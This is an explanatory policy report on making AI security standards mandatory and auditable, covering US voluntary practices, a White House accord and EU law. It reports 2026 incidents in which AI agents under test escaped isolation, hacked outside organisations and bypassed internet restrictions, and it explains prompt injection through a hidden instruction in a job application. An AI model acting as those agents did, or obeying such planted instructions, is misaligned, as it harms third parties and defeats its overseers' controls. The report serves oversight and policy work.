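# Mandatory, auditable security standards for AI systems, graded by risk and autonomy

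## What makes a security standard for AI mandatory and auditable?

A security standard for artificial intelligence (AI) is a written set of agreed requirements for protecting an AI system from attackers and protecting people from the system. Such standards are voluntary by default, so a company may adopt all, part or none of one. A standard becomes mandatory when a law or contract requires compliance. It is auditable when someone outside the company can examine evidence and determine whether the company complies. Proposals for mandatory, auditable standards mainly concern AI agents, which are systems that take actions such as running programs, sending messages or spending money.

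Since 29 September 2026, an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), has required US federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of AI. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), the order changes no statute and puts no duty on private companies. For now, SI means the same as "artificial intelligence" in federal law, which the U.S. Code's *Definitions* describe as a machine-based system that influences real or virtual environments by making predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives people have set. Terrill (2026), in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, reported that some experts find the new term more aspirational than accurate. The order also started work on a new legal definition, which could matter more than the name because, if Congress adopted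 a wider or narrower one, every law that relies on the present definition could cover different systems.

The US government has also renamed its own AI testing body. The AI Safety Institute at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026). The center now publishes as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

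### One rule in three forms

An AI agent should have access only to what its work requires. This rule applies a principle that security engineers call least privilege, under which every user and program gets only the permissions its job needs. The rule is currently a guideline, meaning published advice that nobody has to follow. It is one of ten voluntary practices in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which NIST issued in October 2026 with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The table compares the agencies' wording with two invented versions, the first as a standards body might draft it and the second as a legislature might.

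| Form | Wording | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Guideline | Limit the agent's access "to what is necessary to perform intended tasks" (NIST, NSA and CISA) | Nobody |
| Standard (invented) | The organisation shall keep a list of every system, tool and data store that each agent can reach, with the task that requires it. The agent's credentials shall open nothing outside the list. | Organisations that choose the standard, or whose customers demand it by contract |
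| Legal requirement (invented) | No one may operate a covered agent unless its access meets the standard. The regulator may inspect the list and the credentials, and may fine the operator for each agent that fails. | Every operator of a covered agent |

The guideline leaves readers to judge what a given agent needs, so two competent engineers could disagree and both honestly claim to follow it. The invented standard replaces that judgement with an examiner's comparison of the list and the credentials. An operator could still pass by putting everything on the list, so a careful drafter would also limit what may go on it. The legal version adds almost nothing technical, but it specifies who must comply, lets an official inspect, and attaches a penalty.

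Guidelines can gain some legal weight without legislation. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect the ten practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a company designed and deployed its AI with reasonable care, even though the agencies state that the document is not legal guidance. If they are right, a court would still apply the benchmark only after somebody sued, whereas a legal requirement applies before anything goes wrong.

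### Who checks, and what the check is called

A conformity assessment is any procedure that shows whether something meets stated requirements. The term comes from product standards, where the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) sets the vocabulary. In ISO's *Conformity assessment*, the thing assessed can be a product, service, process, claim, system or person, and the requirements can come from a standard, regulation or contract.

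The supplier, the customer or an independent body can check whether an AI system meets a security standard. ISO calls these first-party, second-party and third-party assessment. The supplier, which can publish its own declaration of conformity, knows the system best but gains most from a pass. The customer wants to find the faults but usually sees only what the supplier shows. An independent body has no stake in the sale and, at least on paper, the fewest conflicts of interest. But it starts out knowing the least about the system, and somebody has to pay it.

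Under ISO's neutrality principle, a drafting rule, a standard must allow a supplier, a purchaser or an independent body to assess conformity with it, and must not favor any of them. A company can therefore say it "meets" a standard without disclosing who checked. Any requirement for an outside examiner has to come from another source, normally the law or contract that makes the standard binding.

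People in AI policy use several words for checking almost interchangeably, though the words mean different things. Suppose the thing being checked is the access rule, as written in the invented standard.

- An **evaluation** measures how a model or agent behaves. Testers might give the agent 500 tasks and count how often it tries to open something outside its list. The result is a number, and a number is not yet a verdict.
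- An **audit** is a systematic examination of evidence against stated criteria. The auditor compares the list with the live credentials, reads the logs, perhaps uses the evaluation as one piece of evidence, and reports whether the organisation meets the rule. The audit is independent if the auditor has no stake in the result.
- **Certification** follows when an independent body puts its conclusion in writing, as a certificate that others can rely on. ISO itself certifies nobody; outside certification bodies do that.
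- **Accreditation** sits one level up. An accreditation body examines the auditor or the test laboratory, and formally recognises it as competent and impartial.

Without accreditation, a certificate is backed only by its issuer's reputation. ISO (2020) added "impartiality" and "independence" to its defined terms only in the second edition of its core terminology standard.

### AI agents and the three meanings of security

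An AI agent consists of a model and the software around it. The model, typically a large language model, produces text. The software treats some of that text as commands, carries them out with tools such as a web browser, a payment service or a programming environment, and feeds the results back to the model, which produces the next command. This loop runs until the agent reaches its goal or something stops it. NIST, NSA and CISA similarly define agents as systems that receive information from an environment and act autonomously toward a specified goal, and note that one agent may contain several sub-agents. Agents vary a great deal in how far they act without a person's approval, and an autonomy level grades this.

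"Security" for such a system covers three separate jobs.

One job of AI security is protecting the system from attackers, the traditional work of cybersecurity. In 2024, CISA ran a government and industry exercise on AI incidents, using a working definition that centred on this job. SecurityWeek reported that participants dealt with events that endanger the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the AI system, of other systems it enables or creates, or of the information on these systems.

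Another is protecting the model's weights from theft. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they hold nearly everything that expensive process produced. A thief who copies them can run the model on other machines, outside the developer's monitoring and usage limits, and the developer cannot recall the copy. NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to watch for channels through which an AI agent could itself copy model weights.

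The remaining job is to protect outsiders from the system's own actions, even when it is working as built and no one has broken in. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* explains that a technically secure system can still do harm through wrong outputs, unsafe decisions or unintended actions. For this reason, NIST is considering splitting its main incident-response guidance into one part for cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and possibly another for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

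A control that does one of these jobs may do nothing for the others. Encrypting weights, for example, does not stop an agent from emailing the wrong people. The access rule is unusual because it helps with all three. An attacker who takes over an agent gets only that agent's access, an agent that goes wrong by itself has the same limits, and neither can copy weights that the agent cannot open. A company can still pass a thorough audit of its defences against intruders when nobody has examined what its agents may do to third parties. The words "secure" and "certified" are therefore unclear when applied to AI unless the reader knows which of the three jobs the examiner looked at.

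### Control incidents and cybersecurity incidents

The October 2026 practices define two terms for the third job, "control incident" and "near-miss." In a control incident, one or more agents take significant actions that nobody instructed them to take, and those actions break the policies, controls or security measures that the operator set to define the task or maintain human oversight. A near-miss is an event that fell short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The agencies distinguish a control incident, where the AI system is the source, from a cybersecurity incident under federal law, where a system or its information is the target. A cybersecurity incident is roughly an event that unlawfully endangers information or an information system, or that violates security policies.

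Cases make the difference plain. If a thief copies customer records from a company's server, that is a cybersecurity incident and no agent need be involved. If an agent under test slips out of its test environment and breaks into another firm's computers without instruction, the event is both. And if an agent moves machinery, contacts strangers or makes payments outside its limits, it may have caused a control incident without touching anyone's computer security. (The border is softer than the source-and-target contrast suggests, because the statutory definition also takes in breaches of acceptable-use policies, and an unauthorised payment could be one.)

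Such events have already happened. Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 incidents of agents taking unauthorised actions in training or evaluation, according to a count by the co-founder of the security company Mitiga in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* About half of the incidents reached an outside party. He puts the true number above 80, though that is his own tally and his company sells security.

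The agencies read the word "uninstructed" in the definition narrowly, so an action counts as instructed whether the operator or an attacker directed it. The main example of an attacker directing an action is prompt injection. A language model receives its operator's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell commands from content. An attacker can therefore place a command in something the agent will read. For example, a job applicant could include a line in white letters on a white page asking the reader to forward all the other applications to an outside address. A human recruiter would not see the line, but an agent summarising the applications may treat it as an order. If the agent can send email, the attacker could then get the applications without stealing a password or breaking into a server.

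The agencies' rule treats that action as instructed by the attacker, so the injection does not count as the primary cause of a control incident. The same applies to a deliberate backdoor, a hidden behaviour that someone planted in a model to respond to a trigger. The rule is sensible because, as lawyers put it in the National Law Review, the question is whether the agent itself departed from its mandate, and an agent that obeyed a forged order needs different repairs from one that acted on its own initiative.

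The TechRadar article treats the rule's exclusion as a blind spot. This is a fair criticism, because the applicants in the example lose their privacy no matter who gave the order. Federal law may still treat the event as a cybersecurity incident, but a mandatory standard that required reports only of control incidents would miss it.

Telling the two apart also takes time. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a NIST workshop warned that ordinary monitoring may miss prompt injection entirely, and that AI systems can behave differently under similar conditions, which makes an incident hard to reproduce. An operator may know within minutes that its agent did something forbidden but need weeks to learn why. A duty that depends on the cause is therefore harder to enforce than one that depends on the act.

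### Four conditions

A security standard for AI is both mandatory and auditable when it meets four conditions:

1. It applies to a defined set of systems, so that an operator can tell whether its own system is among them.
2. Its requirements have a pass or fail outcome, so that two competent examiners with the same evidence would normally agree.
3. Someone has a right to check, which the company cannot refuse.
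4. Failure has a consequence, such as a fine, a lost certificate, a lost contract or a ban on operating the system.

A security standard is mandatory when it specifies which systems it covers and what happens if a company doesn't comply, and auditable when its requirements can be tested and outsiders have the right to check them. If a rule has penalties but no testable requirements, companies have to guess what it requires and regulators argue about it. Even a precise rule depends on the company's word if no outsider may check compliance.

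The October practices meet none of these conditions, which is reasonable for a document that its publishers call voluntary. They address organisations that train or evaluate "highly capable" agents but set no threshold for that term. They recommend a strict list of permitted network connections "where possible", so an auditor cannot fail a company for deciding that it was not possible. Their definition of a control incident includes breaches of "implicit" policies, which are unwritten, so an auditor has no text to check against. The agencies encourage work with independent external auditors but give those auditors no right of entry, and a company that ignores the practices faces no penalty under them.

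The White House Accord on Super Intelligence comes closer in one respect, because on paper it provides for a checker. The president and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed it on the same day as the renaming order. It calls for internal controls, an internal team that verifies them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that oversees the rest. But the auditor checks whether the controls operate "as intended", and in the accord's published outline the company itself decides what is intended. No law requires the company to let the auditor in, either. Arnold & Porter point out that a signatory that breaks its commitments could still face action for deceptive practices or, if it is a listed company, action from the securities regulator for misleading investors. Those penalties are for false promises, so a company that made no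 promise, or described its weak security honestly, would not incur them.

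## Are voluntary security guidelines enough?

Voluntary guidelines can protect people if the right organisations follow them. For AI agents, those are the few companies that train and test the most capable agents, and the far larger number of businesses and public bodies that use finished agents. Governments published a guideline for each group in 2026. That spring and summer, agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers. The events of 2026 are only a rough test of whether voluntary guidelines are enough, because the guideline for companies that train and test agents was published after the break-ins.

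### What the agencies recommend

The guideline for organisations that use agents came first. CISA (2026) released it on 1 May with the NSA and the cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guide, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), mainly advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access.

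The agencies group the dangers into five types: excessive permissions, poor design or set-up, unexpected behaviour, failures that spread between connected agents and tools, and difficulty tracing what caused an action. In one of their scenarios, a company gives a purchasing agent wide access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at the start. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and can then do everything the agent can, including changing contracts and approving payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out each step.

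The agencies recommend controls for each stage of an agent's life. Developers should give each agent its own identity and test it in a sealed environment. Organisations deploying it should start with little access and widen it as they gain experience, and operators should require a person's approval before any high-impact action. The designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions those are. The agencies call such oversight "not optional safeguards but essential prerequisites", but their guide is not binding. They also open the guide by noting that agents already support mission-critical work in defence and critical infrastructure. That is hard to reconcile with their advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks, and it suggests that some organisations were already using agents for riskier work before the agencies gave that advice.

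The October practices are for companies that train and evaluate agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes CISA as saying they are aimed particularly at unreleased agents "with reduced safeguards". The agencies want these companies to build their controls expecting that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

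Before a training run or a test, the developer should restrict the agent's access, send any permitted network traffic through a monitored gateway, and attack its own controls to find weak points. It should start the run or test only when senior leaders accept the risk. During the run, it should watch for agents that stray, for instance by planting decoys that no agent has a reason to touch, and it should have a policy for shutting agents down, including when the monitoring itself fails. Afterwards, it should keep the model and its environment for investigators, and restart only after confirming that the monitors and shutdown mechanisms work. The agencies ask developers to voluntarily report control incidents and near-misses to CAISSI and the NSA, and to disclose them to the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible.

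This is good engineering advice. ExecutiveGov reports that the drafters drew on CAISI's experience of testing frontier models securely. If the advice has a weakness, it is that companies may not follow it, and outsiders may not be able to tell whether they do.

### The accord and its December deadline

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 added promises from six named companies. In the copy that the president posted online, the companies agreed to accept outside auditors and to try to ensure that their AI tools do not hack into technical systems in unintended ways, according to the Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Five days later the president announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*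 pointed out that nothing published by then gave the task force a role in enforcing the accord.

On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed on deadlines, according to a White House statement quoted in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for putting internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls, and each "will aim to" have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

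Deadlines make the accord easier to check, since from January anyone can ask a signatory who its auditor is, but they do not make it binding. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), which quotes the news site Semafor, still calls the accord nonbinding. The parts of the statement that Reuters quotes set no penalty for missing a deadline, give the auditor no specific rights of access, and do not require anyone to publish the auditor's findings.

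The companies also hire their auditors oddly early, a month before the minimum standards have to exist. An auditor who starts work on 1 January may have only its client's drafts to check the controls against. Even in February the standards will be "internal", and the quoted passages do not mention government approval of them.

### What went wrong in 2026

Four of the roughly 30 incidents in the TechRadar count show the range.

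The largest was an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when they broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI established only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. OpenAI had intended to keep the agents isolated, but it failed to do so and also failed to trace the attack to its own test before Hugging Face disclosed it.

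Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during evaluations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that a malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems. Anthropic had misconfigured the evaluations and lacked a check that the test environment matched its design. The earliest evaluation took place in April, at least three months before the disclosure. The delay does not prove concealment, because Anthropic may not have noticed the breaches immediately.

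The next case did far less damage. Between May and August, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing. MeriTalk's mid-October article *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* attributes the figures to the New York Times and describes the case as recently reported. So the public learned of the last applications at least six weeks after the agents sent them. The agents evidently had no effective limit on which live websites they could use.

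On 20 September an OpenAI agent in a training run got past its internet restrictions and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI stopped the run and disclosed the incident by 25 September, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The safeguard failed, but the company noticed quickly. The Associated Press linked OpenAI's pause in training that month to other incidents in which agents had probed US government websites over the summer.

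Neither company had the October practices at the time. The May guide came too late for the earliest of Anthropic's evaluations, in April, but both companies had it for most of the period. In it, the six agencies advised testing agents in sealed environments and keeping high-risk agents apart. OpenAI was evidently trying to do something similar in July. In at least three of the four cases, the problem was more that a company's safeguard did not work as intended, and nobody found out in time, than that the company rejected sensible advice.

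### Would a binding rule have prevented them?

A legal duty to isolate agents would have changed little at OpenAI in July, because OpenAI already intended to isolate them. A duty to show an outsider that the isolation works is more promising. The table lists the four incidents and the kind of rule most likely to have helped in each. The last column is a judgement based on brief public accounts, and a full investigation could overturn it.

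| Incident | What was missing or failed | Rule most likely to help | Probable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face, July | Isolation and prompt detection | Independent attempts to break the isolation, and automatic shutdown | A shorter attack, possibly none |
| Anthropic's evaluations, from April | A correctly configured test environment | A check of the live settings before every run | Prevention |
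| Visa applications, May to August | A limit on which websites agents could use | An enforced list of permitted connections | Prevention |
| OpenAI's training run, September | A restriction strong enough to hold | Independent attempts to break the restriction | Uncertain |

Anthropic's evaluations are the clearest case for a mandate. A misconfiguration is a difference between the settings engineers intended and the settings in force, so an examiner can find it by comparing the two. But developers set up new evaluations all the time, and an auditor who visits once a year would probably miss a mistake made the week after the visit. The rule would have to require a check before each run, and the auditor would examine whether the company performs those checks.

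Capable agents that search for gaps are a harder problem. The agencies expect agents to find weaknesses often, and a rule can only require defences that somebody knows how to build. A mandate might therefore do more to shorten these incidents than to prevent them. Even shutting agents down is not simple. Participants at NIST's May workshop warned that isolating one computer may not stop an agent with access to several connected services, ExecutiveGov reports. An operator may also have to cancel the agent's credentials.

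A duty to report would not have prevented any of the four incidents. In Anthropic's case, it could have limited the damage by getting a warning to the three organisations sooner, if Anthropic already knew. In the Hugging Face case, it would have achieved little before 20 July, because OpenAI had not yet realised it had anything to report.

The scope of a rule matters even more than its content. All four incidents happened in internal training or testing, and many AI rules apply only once a company sells a system or offers it to the public. Such a law could require every control in the table and still not have covered any of these incidents. Extending the law to testing would address this, but it would also bring inspectors into the work that companies guard most closely, and into experiments designed to find out what an unsafe agent would do.

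### The argument over mandates

The first argument for binding rules is that developers have too little incentive to test their security. A developer that spends an extra week testing its isolation bears the delay and computing costs itself, but much of the benefit goes to outsiders such as Hugging Face, who will never know that the testing protected them. A company that considers only its own costs and benefits will therefore test less than the public would want. Competition makes this worse, because a rival that skips the extra week releases its product first.

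Competitive pressure can weaken voluntary commitments. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but in February 2026 it dropped the pledge and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Companies can more easily adopt safety measures when they are comfortably ahead, which may never happen in a close race. A binding rule eases the problem by imposing the same requirements on every competitor within the law's reach, though developers in other countries could carry on as before.

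On 16 September, a coalition of 20 organisations, including Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, asked the US Senate for mandatory independent audits and for safety standards that the government sets and enforces. Their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), also asked that states remain free to go further than Congress. The letter is short and political, and its signatories do not describe what a standard should contain or show that one would have stopped the summer's incidents. They argue more persuasively that neither the public nor lawmakers can tell whether companies are keeping their own security commitments, and that under voluntary disclosure each company decides how much to reveal. This argument does not depend on companies acting in bad faith, since OpenAI itself did not know for a week what its agents had done.

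The Trump administration takes the opposite view. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2026) presents the removal of "onerous regulations" as an achievement and objects to the cost of complying with rules that vary from state to state. Jay Clayton, Trump's pick for AI czar, has argued that consumer-protection and product-liability law can already deal with harm from AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. He also rejects a pause in development because, he says, other countries would continue.

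The complaint about varying state laws is a good argument against fifty different sets of rules, but it does not apply to a single federal standard. The coalition cannot fully rely on this reply, however, because it wants states to keep the right to add their own requirements. Clayton's point about foreign competition is an objection to a pause, not to a security standard. Some of the standard's requirements would directly serve his purpose, since foreign rivals gain most from American companies that guard their model weights badly.

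The advantage of existing liability law is that lawmakers do not have to predict the technology, because a court can judge after the event whether the developer behaved reasonably. But a victim has to know whom to sue, and Hugging Face could not have learned that from OpenAI until OpenAI knew it. A victim also needs a loss large enough to justify a lawsuit. Twenty unfinished visa forms are probably not enough, even though the failure behind them could matter a great deal in another setting.

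The administration's position has also shifted a little. By 17 October Clayton was saying that the task force was considering mandatory incident reporting, and he told developers whose products hack into websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." He has compared the government's approach to its promotion of both aviation and aviation safety. The comparison helps his opponents at least as much, because US regulators certify airliners before they carry passengers. (Whether mandates of that sort have improved security in other industries is a separate question, with its own evidence.)

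A more technical objection is that the field changes too fast for law, and the six agencies' May guide supports it. The guide describes standards for agents as immature and warns that existing evaluations can react to small changes in wording and capture only part of real conditions, which makes reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible". If a legislature wrote one of today's behavioural tests into law, a company could pass the test, advertise the result and still operate a dangerous agent. According to MeriTalk, NIST sees a similar problem in incident response, where methods designed for conventional software "may fracture" when organisations apply them to AI.

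This objection is right about tests of how an agent behaves, but it is much weaker against ordinary engineering controls. An examiner can already check whether an agent's network connections match a list, whether the agent can tamper with its own logs, and whether the shutdown mechanism works. A mandate could begin with these controls. It would not cover the hardest part, which is what a capable agent does when it meets a barrier, and a legislator who claimed otherwise would be overselling it.

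Opponents of mandates can also point to precautions that companies took without any legal order. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It later shelved the planned October release of a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. These decisions were expensive, and they suggest that competitive pressure does not always override safety. Much of what the public knows about the incidents also comes from company disclosures.

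Supporters of mandates reply that the companies stopped only after something had gone wrong, and each chose for itself how long to stop and what would justify restarting. A company can also withdraw such restraint at will, as Anthropic did with its pledge. In Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits for all frontier developers, says that oversight becomes harder as models grow more powerful. If so, relying on each company to notice its own failures will work less well over time.

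A badly designed mandate could still reduce this openness. A company that expects a fine for every incident it finds has a reason to look less carefully. Lawmakers could reduce the risk by penalising concealment, late reports and missing controls, while treating honestly reported incidents leniently. This leniency would weaken the deterrent against the incidents themselves, but without the reports a regulator would know little about which incidents it needs to deter.

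The industry does not uniformly oppose regulation. When the president signed an order on advanced AI in June 2026, OpenAI's head of global affairs responded that safety frameworks should develop "through democratic institutions" (Fortune, 2026), and some industry leaders asked for federal regulation in the autumn. It is unclear how much outside control they would accept in practice. In a September AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans said that AI is developing too fast, though this does not necessarily mean they support compulsory audits. The Super Intelligence Force had 120 days to make its recommendations, so they are due in February 2027. By then Democrats will control Congress, where members of both parties have been circulating bills and drafts on AI regulation.

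## Which security rules for AI are already binding?

The European Union, China and three US states (California, New York and Illinois) have enacted binding rules that affect AI security. Most of these rules let companies assess themselves, and the EU's most detailed security duties don't start until December 2027. The EU's rules mainly concern attackers, California's concern catastrophic risks and stolen model weights, and China's mostly concern what a chatbot may write.

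### The EU's duty for high-risk systems

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. Broadly, these are AI safety components in regulated products such as medical devices (Annex I) and systems for sensitive uses such as hiring (Annex III).

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and keep it throughout their lifecycle. The provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. Robustness means being "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, including those that arise when the system interacts with people or other systems. Cybersecurity means resisting outsiders who try to change the system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its weaknesses.

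The article lists the attacks that a provider must guard against where appropriate. Take a system that screens job applications:

- In **data poisoning**, an attacker slips doctored applications into the training data, so that the system learns to favour a certain phrase.
- In **model poisoning**, the attacker tampers with a ready-made component before the provider builds on it.
- An **adversarial example** is an input that tricks the finished system, such as an application with a hidden instruction.
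- A **confidentiality attack** extracts other applicants' data, or details of the model, from the system's answers.

The last item on the list is "model flaws". The provider needs measures to prevent, detect and respond to such attacks, and to contain and repair the damage.

Article 15 therefore deals well with attackers but poorly with an agent's own actions. If an agent breaks into another company's computers without being told to, a regulator applying Article 15 would have to call the break-in an error, fault or inconsistency. Those terms are a poor fit if the agent broke in because it was pursuing its task effectively. The Act's separate duties on risk management and human oversight might fill part of the gap.

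The article's wording is also hard to test, partly because it sets no minimum for any of the three qualities. It directs the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness, but that provision does not mention cybersecurity. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal challenges and shortcomings in this article and in the Act's equivalent for general-purpose models.

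The Act's high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The legislators postponed the duties because the technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities and assessment bodies.

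A provider that lawfully sold one copy of a system before the relevant date can keep selling identical copies without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed. The exemption may not last long for agents, because suppliers often replace the underlying model, and a regulator could treat that as a significant change.

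Once the duties apply, Article 99 of the Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. For smaller companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts.

### Most providers will assess themselves

The rules carry large fines, but they don't always require an outside examiner. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, the provider carries out the conformity assessment alone in seven of the eight areas of use that Annex III covers, including education, employment, essential services and law enforcement.

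Biometric systems, such as facial recognition, are the exception. Their providers must use a notified body (an organisation that a member state has designated to assess products) unless they have fully applied the EU's official technical standards or specifications. If they have, they may choose to assess themselves instead.

AI in an Annex I product goes through that product's assessment procedure. If a medical device already needs a notified body, that body also examines the AI requirements. But the Omnibus clarifies that adding an AI safety component does not oblige a manufacturer to hire a notified body if product law lets it rely on official standards instead. To use this option, the manufacturer must also have applied standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements.

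In a self-assessment, the provider verifies its own quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and checks its design and development process, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, which reproduces the legal text. In an external assessment, a notified body examines the quality system and the documentation, then keeps the quality system under surveillance, according to the European Commission's *Annex VII*.

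Suppose a company sells an agent that reads job applications and rejects weak candidates. Employment is one of the seven areas, so the agent can go on sale without an outsider testing whether a hidden instruction can take it over. The provider writes the documentation, judges whether its own defences are "appropriate" and signs the declaration of conformity, so a careless provider can approve an agent with weak defences.

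The EU made this choice because notified bodies competent to examine AI are scarce, and requiring one for every high-risk system could leave providers waiting for months. But the Act lets the Commission extend outside assessment to the other seven areas, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

Authorities can also investigate after a system goes on sale. National regulators normally do this, but the Omnibus gives the job to the AI Office, part of the Commission, when the same company or group made both the system and its underlying general-purpose model. Exceptions include AI in Annex I products and certain systems that law enforcement authorities provide. The AI Office can demand information and inspect premises, so a provider cannot refuse a check. However, the Act schedules no routine inspections, so a provider may never be checked.

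### The European security standard

EU product law usually states goals and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, systems that meet the standard get a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume they also meet the legal requirements it covers, unless evidence shows otherwise. The standard remains voluntary, but a provider that doesn't follow it has to prove some other way that its system complies with the law.

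The standard intended for the cybersecurity part of Article 15, CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026), is a draft, so following it creates no presumption of conformity. Its entry in the Lithuanian catalogue gives the dates of the public enquiry as 15 May to 14 July 2026.

CEN and CENELEC (2025), the two European organisations responsible for the standards, have tried to make up time by allowing AI standards to skip the final formal vote if the public enquiry goes well. They would then leave comments from the enquiry for the next version. They call this exceptional and temporary, and it is understandable given how late the standards are, but the first edition could contain mistakes that reviewers have already reported.

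The draft, CEN and CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), sets out measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each attack listed in Article 15. It requires testing, including tests that combine several attacks, and defines prompt injection that arrives through documents and web content. Yet the parts that matter most for an agent are short. Threats to generative AI take up about one of the draft's more than 50 pages, and the acceptance criteria for tests take up less than one, though length is a crude measure.

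The draft does not cover conventional cybersecurity, such as protecting the servers. Most control incidents are also outside its scope, because it defines an incident as an event that endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the AI system or its assets. If an agent attacks someone else's computer but its own system stays intact, the attack is not an incident under this definition.

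The draft also lets a provider replace a technique that is "not reasonably attainable" with another measure if it justifies the choice in its documentation. This is a sensible allowance for an immature field. For most high-risk systems, though, the provider that writes the justification is also the only one that has to approve it before sale. (Another European standard, ETSI EN 304 223, sets baseline security requirements for AI systems and is voluntary too.)

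### AI under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is a general security law for hardware and software products that connect to a device or network. It applies to an AI assistant that a customer installs on a laptop, but usually not to a chatbot that people reach only through a website, unless a covered product needs that chatbot to work.

Manufacturers may not sell products with known exploitable vulnerabilities and must fix new ones during a support period. These main duties apply from 11 December 2027. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities, with a first warning within 24 hours. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover.

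Under the Omnibus, a high-risk system that complies with the Cyber Resilience Act is also deemed to meet the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, but only to the extent that its declaration of conformity covers them. A declaration that covers only passwords and updates, for example, would not show that the system resists poisoned training data.

Most manufacturers can assess themselves under this law as well. However, an outside body must be involved for certain security-critical products, such as firewalls, even when the product is also a high-risk AI system that its provider could otherwise assess alone. An AI product in one of these categories may therefore get an independent security examination that the AI Act does not require.

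### The most capable models

The EU AI Act sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs to this class once its training has used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. *Article 55*, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, requires these providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The cybersecurity duty is the EU's clearest rule against the theft of model weights.

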